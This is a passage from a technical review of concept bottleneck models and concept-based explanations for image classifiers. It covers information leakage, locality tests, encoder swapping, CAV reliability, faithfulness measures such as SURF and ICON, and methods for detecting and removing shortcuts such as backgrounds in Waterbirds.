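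Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. A model respects locality if each concept's value depends only on the part of the image that shows the concept. They used three tests:

1. Search for the change outside the concept's region that alters its value the most, however unnatural the image becomes.
2. Among real images with the same true value of the concept, find the largest difference in the predicted value.
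3. Black out the concept's own region, then the region of an unrelated concept, and compare the effects.

The first test used pictures of up to eight shapes in fixed places, each a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others. The models identified every shape correctly. Yet changes elsewhere in the picture moved a concept's value by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Neither weight penalties nor training on such altered images solved the problem without lowering accuracy.

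This test is very strict, since such images would not occur in practice. The same type of deep network did well when the researchers blacked out whole shapes. Covering a shape changed the network's value for that shape by 0.50, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.05.

The networks also failed the milder test on real photographs. For birds, covering the relevant body part changed a concept's value by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was blacked out, which Raman and colleagues attribute to inference from the body or head. The corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095 for everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons, and 0.035 and 0.034 for concept embedding models on birds.

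The difference between the drawn shapes and the birds probably comes from the data. Bird features are correlated, and the dataset's species-level labels strengthen the correlation. Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept correlates strongly enough with enough others, a predictor can detect it accurately without using any evidence of it. In the second test, training on more varied combinations of concepts made the values more consistent.

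A concept predictor can have poor locality without leaking information. If tail colour could always be predicted from head colour, a tail-colour value based on the head would contain nothing beyond the true tail colour, so nothing would leak. The explanation would still name the wrong part of the bird, and the value would be wrong for a bird with an unusual tail. A hospital tag that raises the value for "bone spur" also violates locality. This is leakage too if the tag gives the label predictor more information about the grade than the true bone spurs would.

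### Swapping encoders between models

If the concept "black wings" represents black wings in two separately trained models, the concept encoder of one should work with the label predictor of the other. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained five joint models that differed only in their random starting points and tested every swap of encoders and predictors between them.

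On birds, accuracy was 70.7% with the original pairs and 70.2% after swapping. They then used simple coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the weight λ of the concept loss:

| λ | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, swapped pairs | Correct concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With five classes, random guessing gives about 20% accuracy. At the smaller weights, each model had learned a code that only its own label predictor could use. Accuracy after swapping label predictors varied widely between pairs of models because two codes sometimes matched by chance.

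The researchers used λ = 1 for the bird test, whereas Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their joint bird model, so the result does not show that the standard version is free of hidden information. Swapping also cannot detect a shortcut that all five models share. If every encoder infers tail colour from the head, or "bone spur" from a hospital tag, the encoders remain interchangeable. Bird models can therefore pass the swap test but fail the locality test.

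Comparing several encoders can still expose an unreliable concept in a single image. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, five encoders gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, another dark species, and much of the uncertainty about the label came from that concept.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one encoder with five label predictors at once, each receiving the concept values with a random fifth set to zero. A private code then has to work for all five predictors. At λ = 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, but only 62.3% of the concept values were correct. A larger λ worked much better.

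### Random words as concepts

Tapli and colleagues replaced a bottleneck model's concept list with random strings of letters and, separately, with words from an article on Roman law. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes stayed above 85% in both cases.

In label-free models and similar designs, the concept layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the result by another matrix W_f. These two steps are equivalent to multiplying by the single matrix W = W_f W_c. Given enough concepts, the model can therefore behave like an ordinary linear classifier, regardless of what the concepts are named.

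To prevent this, Tapli and colleagues split the concept layer in two and set negative values to zero in between. Using random words instead of proper concepts then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, so accuracy did depend on the concepts. But the model reached around 60% with random words, compared with about 85% with proper concepts and 1% from guessing, so plenty of information still got through.

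They also propose a check that needs no trained bottleneck. For each image, it takes the 100 concepts that a model such as CLIP matches best, turns their scores into proportions and computes the entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts dominate and reaches ln 100, about 4.61, if all 100 score equally. On the ImageNet classes, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-labelled attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. A low value shows that a concept list suits the images, but not that a model trained on the list will use the concepts as named.

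Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random directions in activation space as concepts. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of directions, and bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless concepts have the values a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − 2a₂. The label predictor can recover a₁ and a₂ from these two values and classify the image as if there were no bottleneck. Real layers have hundreds of activations or more, but these tend to vary together, so a moderate number of random sums may be enough to recover them.

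### Label predictors that hide bad concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues then measured the quality of the concepts in post-hoc models. They used computer-generated images of single objects with known shape, colour and texture, and compared two label predictors. One was trained as usual on the predicted concepts. The other, an oracle, applied the correct rule linking true concepts to classes, so it works only if the concept values represent the concepts they are named after. Random guessing would be correct about 3% of the time.

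| How the concept layer learned the concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, oracle predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from the task, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Abstract patterns, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Images from the task, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
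| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was nearly perfect every time because it learned to use whatever the concept layer produced. The last row also shows that concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are probably absent from any one image, so a model that predicts "absent" too often can have high concept accuracy and still be useless to the oracle.

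Abstract patterns caused problems because they look unlike the objects in the task, although both can be "striped". This matters for post-hoc bottlenecks, which often use a probe dataset from another source. To estimate the risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the probe images from the task images. The more easily it separates them, the worse the concepts transfer, with a correlation above 0.9 in their tests. An engineer can run this check without concept labels for the task images.

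Wrong labels are a different problem. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, as the second row shows, but systematic ones do not. If the labelling model labels a boat whenever it detects water, for example, the concept layer learns water under the name "boat". Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. This correlation is a poor guide by itself, since it was lowest for Grounding DINO, whose concepts did worst with the oracle.

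They treat unfaithful concepts as a separate fault from leakage, and either can occur without the other. The "boat" value, for example, is misleading even if it contains no hidden information about the label.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to pass only yes-or-no answers to the label predictor, as Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. In the example with two species, both birds then have the values (1, 0), and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Even with rounding, an encoder could still signal the class through wrong answers, but these would lower concept accuracy, so a test could detect them.

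Others keep the decimals but penalise what they hide. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that standard training requires each value to predict its concept but never requires it to contain nothing else. In the worst case, a value could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. They add a third term to the loss:

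L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C(j) + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the raw value for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The new term pulls zⱼ towards the same value for all images with the concept, which leaves less variation that could carry hidden information. It also determines which value to insert when correcting a concept.

To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list. They trained small classifiers to guess these properties from the true concepts alone and from the true concepts plus the bottleneck's values. "Hidden information" in the table below is the share of uncertainty about the omitted properties that the bottleneck's values removed. The first task is to recognise the shape of an object in pictures of a robot arm.

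| Model | Robot arm: hidden information | Robot arm: accuracy | Birds: hidden information | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

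On the robot arm, a model that builds on Havasi's yes-or-no design reached 24.2%, about the same as the model with the high penalty. Roughly 75 points of the standard bottleneck's accuracy therefore came from something other than the listed concepts. The bird results are less clear because there was little hidden information to begin with, and the amount varied by about one point between runs.

The penalty also made corrections more useful. The standard bottleneck sometimes made more errors as users corrected more concepts, while models with a low or medium penalty generally improved the most. On an animal dataset where all the models leaked little information, they responded to corrections almost equally well.

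Sparsity limits leakage by reducing the number of values that can contribute to a decision. De Santis and colleagues point out that in models without such a limit, the top concepts in an explanation may contribute far less than all the others combined, so the explanation covers little of the decision. Sparsity can also lower accuracy, as it did at five concepts in the previous section. It doesn't help if a single value reveals the class, as in the joint models with one concept.

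*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses spatial constraints to address locality. It computes a heatmap for every concept and uses these maps to calculate the concept values. A weighted sum of the concept maps gives a map for the class. On a dataset with ten classes and outlines of the labelled attributes, class accuracy was 99.1%, slightly above the 98.7% of an earlier CLIP-based bottleneck, so the constraints did not visibly reduce accuracy there. Locality improved modestly, with about 45% of the highlighted area inside the correct outline, compared with 39% for the earlier model. On a stricter measure of overlap, the new model did slightly worse, at 16% against 17%.

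### Whether leakage is always harmful

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues described hybrid models, which add unnamed values to the bottleneck that can carry whatever the concepts miss. Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper defends this kind of design on the grounds that concept lists are almost always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. It concludes that some leakage is necessary and that researchers should control it instead of trying to eliminate it.

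The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The information R that the model keeps beyond the concepts must cover what they leave out about the label, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the image. And what the model knows about a concept must sit in the part of the bottleneck that a correction replaces. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts set to their true values), y)

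This trains the label predictor to be right after a full correction, so it has to take the corrected values into account while still using the rest.

The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed values and the new term reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid was also more accurate on average across different numbers of corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid belonged to the same concepts as in the independent model. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent models with different random starts, and 2.0 between the independent model and a hybrid without the new term.

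Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can ruin interventions. With the short concept list, several leaky designs hardly responded to corrections until the training included L_int. The experiments show that leakage often makes a model impossible to correct by default, but does not always do so.

The case for interpretability is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics rarely define the term, that a leaky model scores as well as a clean one on the usual measures, and that a partial explanation is better than an inaccurate model. But the five largest weights do not show how much 500 smaller ones contribute together. With several concepts corrected, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 corrected, so some of its decisions probably depend on information that those concepts don't contain. Almudévar and colleagues judge this trade-off differently and treat a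 drop in task accuracy at equal concept accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on hidden information.

The two sides agree more about design than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unnamed value to hold information the concepts miss, so that the named values represent only their concepts. For debugging, this separation matters more than the total amount of leakage. An engineer can measure how often predictions change when she blocks the unnamed values, as Debot and Marra do with side channels, but extra information hidden in the "bone spur" value appears to be evidence of a bone spur.

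Espinosa Zarlenga's defence sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, but they are the main concern for someone debugging a model. A hybrid model's unnamed values could carry information about the hospital tag, as could the second predictor in post-hoc bottleneck models, even if the model responds well to every correction. Measuring the effect of the unnamed values would show that the model uses something besides the concepts, but identifying it as the tag would require another method.

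## Tests of whether post hoc concept explanations match the model

A concept score for a trained network also depends on the probe images and the method used to compute it. An explanation can therefore make a concept look important when the network doesn't use it, or omit one that the network does use.

### One network, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same network twice, changing only the probe dataset. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Both datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, consist of photographs in which people labelled objects and their parts.

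The simplest of the tested methods fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the true concept labels, and uses the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation. For hockey arenas, these included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" when the labels came from the ADE20k dataset, but were "plaything" and "road" when they came from Pascal. For corn fields, "dog" was a top concept only with Pascal, where 12% of images contain dogs, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

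Two other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. One of them, NetDissect, labels single neurons with the concept they respond to most. About half of 123 neurons got very different labels from the two datasets (the paper gives both 60 and 69 as the count). One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Neurons that respond to several concepts explain few of these differences, since only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels.

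To test TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was below 0.1, although both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two sets of images, and each can give a different TCAV score.

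They also propose checking whether a probe dataset suits a network by resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on the probe images to imitate the original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits for any explanation built from the same images, since concept labels carry less information than the full activations.

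They advise choosing probe images that resemble the training data. This matters because the detectors that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on abstract patterns were 98% accurate on other patterns but did much worse on the objects in the task. An engineer testing for a hospital tag should therefore take her examples from knee X-rays and check the detector on X-rays too.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

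Explaining a prediction of "bedroom" by the concept "bed" assumes that the network can recognise beds. To test such assumptions, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each labelled concept from a network's activations. They scored concepts and classes by normalised average precision. This score is high when images with the concept or class rank above those without it, and it corrects for how common the concept or class is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

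The class "bathroom" scored 43.3% for learnability, but the five most important concepts in one explanation of it all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All ten scenes examined had at least one top concept that was harder to learn than the scene. The network may therefore recognise bathrooms in some other way, and the concepts may merely occur in the same pictures.

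This evidence is indirect. Some concepts had little more than ten labelled images, so a low score may reflect scarce examples rather than the network's inability to detect the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but they call this condition necessary, not sufficient. A hospital tag, for example, is probably very easy to detect whether or not the network uses it.

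### Detecting a concept without having seen it

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built CAVs that were wrong on purpose, to find out whether the usual quality check would expose them. That check is the accuracy of the linear classifier that produces the CAV. Their procedure for a concept such as "horse" is:

1. Train an ordinary concept classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
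2. Run it on more images without horses until it has mistaken 50 of them for horse images.
3. Train a second classifier with these 50 false positives as the "horse" examples and the original 50 horseless images as the counterexamples.
4. Test both classifiers on the same 200 new images, half of them with horses.

The second classifier yields a false positive CAV. None of its training images contains a horse, so it has to learn whatever the mistakes have in common, perhaps a pasture. Across 148 concepts in a ResNet50, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the false positive ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

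High accuracy does not show that a CAV represents its concept. The experiment is less clear about how much ordinary CAVs depend on correlated features. Because the first classifier selected the false positives, the second would resemble it somewhat anyway. Some false positives may also share real features with the concept, as a donkey does with a horse.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that did not contain the concept. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, barely better than guessing. The edited images look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, but heatmaps also showed that, on average, only 16% of the positive evidence for a concept lay inside the object's outline. For "building", the classifiers often relied on the upper corners of the image, probably to check for sky.

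The CAVs still partly represented their concepts. Moving the activations in the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other ImageNet classes.

Summing each feature map over all positions before training the CAV raised accuracy to 84.8% on normal images and 57.1% on images with new backgrounds. Training the CAV to match the object's outline gave the highest accuracy on new backgrounds (60.7% when combined with summing) but lowered accuracy on normal images to 72.8%. This training also requires object outlines, and it suits objects better than properties such as image contrast.

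Another repair subtracts the part of the CAV v that it shares with the false positive CAV v_fp:

v_new = v − (v · v_fp) v_fp

If v = (0.8, 0.6) and v_fp = (1, 0), removing the part of v that lies along v_fp leaves (0, 0.6). For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in images generated to match the CAV. It would also remove any real features of cars that the two vectors share. A simpler option is to add the false positives to the training set as examples without the concept.

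### Present in the activations but not used

Suppose a skin-cancer network has two activations, one that responds to the rim of a microscope lens and one that responds to melanoma. The melanoma score depends only on the second, with gradient (0, 1). The correct CAV for the lens is (1, 0), which gives a derivative of 0. But if most probe images with a lens also show melanoma, training may produce the CAV (0.8, 0.6). The derivative is then 0.6 for every image and the TCAV score is 1, even though the lens activation has no effect on the melanoma score.

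A practical remedy from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is to train the CAV on images from a single class. If every image shows melanoma, only the lens distinguishes the two sets. The engineer can likewise compare knees of the same severity with and without the tag.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of false alarm in a real skin-cancer classifier. No training image contained a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on one. They inserted lenses into the images used to examine it and raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The score of a linear classifier for the lens rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total across all concepts and classes. The scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout.

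Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the class label together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the class label and an unexplained share, which together total 100%. If two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the stronger one. The unused lens received less than 1% in the last two layers. When they planted the lens as a real shortcut, its share of the final scores rose with the strength of the shortcut, to 43%.

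The early layers encoded the lens in both the sound and the faulty classifiers, but only the faulty ones kept that information through to the prediction. Finding the tag in an early layer of the knee network would therefore give the engineer little evidence that the network's predictions depend on it.

### Deleting concepts and putting them back

A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance and records how fast the class score falls. An insertion test adds them in the same order, or keeps only the top few, and records how much of the score returns. A steep change counts as evidence that the ranking is right. Fel and colleagues used a deletion test to compare CRAFT's ranking of concepts with TCAV's.

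The results need to be compared with those for randomly chosen concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.74% to 79.16% when it used only the top three concepts for each image, and to 54.91% when it used three random ones. The random concepts came from those that supported the prediction, usually about ten per image, so they often overlapped with the top three.

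In some deletion tests, arithmetic partly guarantees the result. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) rebuilds CLIP's class score as a sum of concept contributions and deletes a concept by subtracting its contribution. If the contributions are 3, 2 and 1, deleting the largest must lower the score from 6 to 3. The drop is evidence about CLIP only to the extent that the rebuilt score matches CLIP's own.

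Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons. First, it is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others. The test for ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, while CRAFT's sets the concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the activations. Second, either change can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, for which the network's output may be meaningless.

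Tests of saliency maps face the same problem, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two that try to address it. ROAR retrains the network on the altered images, to separate a pixel's importance from the effect of unfamiliar input. ROAD instead fills the gaps with plausible values, after its designers found that the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. For concepts, *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses an image generator to remove the concept and measures the change in class probability. The edited images look more natural, but the generator may also change other things.

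I think rejecting deletion entirely goes too far for debugging. The engineer wants to know whether removing the tag changes the diagnosis, and a tag is easier to remove cleanly than a concept such as "wheel".

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test that leaves the image and the network unchanged. It checks whether the concepts and importances shown to the user add up to the network's output. Their measure, SURF, computes a substitute score for each class i:

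ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ uᵢₖ

Here uᵢₖ is the amount of the class's k-th concept in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance. The network's last layer also computes a weighted sum, so a perfect match is possible. SURF compares the scores directly and also turns them into probabilities, whose error is

error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

averaged over images. If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. A fifth of the probability has gone to the wrong class.

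They first tested the measures on a perfect explanation made from the last layer's own weights, then randomised its importances, and finally its concepts too. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then 0.883. An older measure, from the method ICE, does not use importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. Another, from ConceptSHAP, trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. In one version, the rebuilt output matched the original network's top class on 9% of images with the perfect explanation and on 97.6% with the random one. A flexible enough final step can make meaningless values look informative, as with random concepts in a bottleneck.

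Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a ResNet50 that sorts pictures into 101 classes, with five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class as the network | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Training to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | Non-negative matrix factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 |
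| ICE | Non-negative matrix factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Several directions per concept | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, from segmented images | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features shared by all classes | 99.2% | 0.195 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Most of them learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, and those concepts work badly on other images. The results also depend on the network. On VGG11, an older network, the sparse autoencoder's error was 0.567, still the lowest of the six methods tested on it.

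CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance rather than weights for a sum, so the rebuilt scores can be on the wrong scale even if the ranking is right. The perfect concepts with random importances produced a similar pattern, with 97.5% agreement on the top class and an error of 0.862. The test shows that a user cannot add up CRAFT's numbers to get the prediction, but it is weaker evidence that CRAFT picks the wrong concepts.

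SURF works only at the last layer, whereas people often look for concepts in earlier ones. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the concepts. The perfect explanation in the first test has one direction per class, so a user can't learn from it why the network chose a class.

One proposed fix, *FACE* (2025), finds concepts by matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, but also trains them to preserve the network's predictions. This should favour patterns that the network uses over patterns that only help to reconstruct its activations.

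### Concepts missing from the list

A large SURF error or a large unexplained share in ICON can indicate that an explanation is incomplete, but neither shows what is missing. Rane and colleagues note that ICON's unexplained share also includes listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

A model can also rely on an unlisted shortcut when the unexplained share is small. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, ICON assigned about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age, less than 1% to a few other concepts, and left 22% unexplained. The 77% could include the influence of an unlisted shortcut that correlates with age. Likewise, if the engineer leaves the hospital tag off her list, its influence could appear under "arthritis".

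Rane and colleagues treat ICON's results as suggestions to test. In a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, ICON pointed to sex as a shortcut. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. An engineer can also test for a shortcut without retraining by swapping tags between X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the left/right markers.

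## Automatic detection of shortcuts and repair through concepts

Concepts that describe a network imperfectly can still be useful for debugging if they help find or remove the fault. Researchers can test this without human participants by training a network on data with a known shortcut, using concepts to find or remove it, and measuring accuracy on images where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

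### Worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for such tests, consists of birds from CUB photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a shortcut because it matches the bird in 95% of the training images, but it matches in only half of the test images.

Bird type and background together define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them:

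worst-group accuracy = min over groups of (correct predictions in the group) / (images in the group).

A classifier that uses only the background would be right on 95% of images like those in the training set. On the test set, it would be right on every waterbird on water and every landbird on land but wrong on all the others, so its overall accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

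CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides a similar test. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because few blond people in the training images are men. The test set has 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. A classifier could misclassify all 180 blond men and lose less than two points of overall accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

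### Bottlenecks as protection

In the background test described earlier, the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues made fewer errors than an ordinary network. That shift was harsher than the one in Waterbirds, since all 200 species changed their backgrounds. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to offer the same protection. The concepts have to be less closely tied to the background than the label is. This is harder with only two classes, because a seabird's beak occurs mostly on waterbirds, and so mostly against water backgrounds.

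The concept list can also contain the shortcut itself. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) trained a post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds with a list that included backgrounds. The model still relied on the shortcut, and its worst-group accuracy was 25.8%, but the bottleneck made this reliance visible because "harbor" and "lake" were among its top concepts for waterbirds.

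### Gradient probes on concept decompositions

An ordinary network has no such list to read, so *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) looks for the shortcut in the network's errors. A landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird still has a landbird's body but probably lacks a land background, so nudging the network's activations towards the correct answer should switch a "land" concept on. A waterbird mistaken for a landbird probably has a land background, so the same kind of nudge should switch "land" off. Concepts for the bird itself should change less consistently.

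The method needs images with class labels but no labels for the background. For the class "landbird", it works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the network classifies as landbirds, cut them into patches, and split the patches' activations into ten concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT.
2. Collect the network's errors: landbirds it missed and waterbirds it took for landbirds.
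3. For each error, compute the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activations a, and take one step that lowers the loss: a′ = a − d∇L, where d is the step size. The network's weights stay the same.
4. Compute the amount of each concept in a and in a′. A concept counts as active if its amount is above zero.
5. Score each concept by S = ½(E_missed + E_false). E_missed is the share of missed landbirds in which the concept switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. E_false is the share of false landbirds in which it switches off, minus the share in which it switches on.
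6. Flag the concepts that score above 0.55.

Suppose the step switches "bamboo" on in eight of ten missed landbirds and off in none, so E_missed is 0.8. Among ten false landbirds, it switches the concept off in seven and on in one, so E_false is 0.6. The score is 0.7, and the method flags "bamboo".

To repair the network, Vitry and colleagues subtract the flagged concepts from each new image's activations and stretch the result to the length of the original activations. In the earlier CRAFT example, the activations (4, 1, 3) consisted of two units of "dirt" and one of "ski pants". Subtracting "dirt" leaves (0, 1, 1), which stretching turns into about (0, 3.6, 3.6). The remaining layers then classify the image as if it contained much more of the "ski pants" concept.

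They compared this with suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. Their third dataset, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original network | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

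On Waterbirds, the method found and reduced the shortcut. An automatic naming tool labeled one flagged landbird concept "bamboo" and one flagged waterbird concept "wave". Overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4%. However, Vitry and colleagues had chosen the threshold of 0.55 partly by checking which Waterbirds concepts showed mostly background. CelebA is a fairer test because they reused the Waterbirds settings there.

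The flagged CelebA concepts correlated only weakly with gender. One concept for "blond" showed long blond hair, which mixes a feature the classifier should use with one it should not. Suppressing the flagged concepts helped, but an engineer looking at them might not have concluded that gender was the problem.

On Colored MNIST, the method found concepts that matched the colours, but suppressing them reduced performance on the worst-performing group. Vitry and colleagues suspect that a digit's colour and shape overlap in the activations, so removing one damages the other.

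The method can also raise false alarms. When the digits' colours were random, the networks had no colour shortcut to learn, but the method still flagged one or two concepts on average. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the images used for the analysis. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would have avoided the false alarms.

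Methods that retrain the network with labels for the shortcut do much better. Vitry and colleagues cite one that retrains only the last layer and reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network. Their own method is for people who have no such labels or cannot retrain. It needs enough errors to analyse, and some of the images must contain the shortcut, so it would be of little use to an engineer who has only knee X-rays that the network almost always classifies correctly.

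### Explaining a single mistake

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from one wrong prediction and ask which concepts would have to change to correct it. They first learn a concept activation vector cᵢ for each of 170 concepts, such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness". For a misclassified image x with the true label y, they then search for amounts wᵢ that minimise

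L(h(g(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ), y) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β‖w‖.

The first term rewards a correct prediction, and the other two keep the changes few and small. If a network has seen dogs only in snow and misclassifies a dog on grass, "snow" should get a large positive amount. Limits on each wᵢ keep the explanation plausible by preventing the search from adding a concept that is already in the image, removing one that is absent, or adding more of a concept than the example images contained.

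The limits matter when a class has two shortcuts. Abid and colleagues trained a network on images of dogs that were either near water or on a bed. A simpler version of the method, which tests one concept at a time, attributed an error to a lack of water even though the misclassified dog was near water. With the limits, the score for "water" dropped.

They trained 20 animal classifiers, each with a different planted shortcut, and explained up to 50 mistakes per classifier. On average, the planted concept was among the explanation's top three concepts in 95% of cases, compared with 91% for the version that tests one concept at a time and 2% for three random concepts. When a network without the planted shortcut classified the same images, the concept was in the top three only 4% of the time, so the method was responding to the network and not just to the image.

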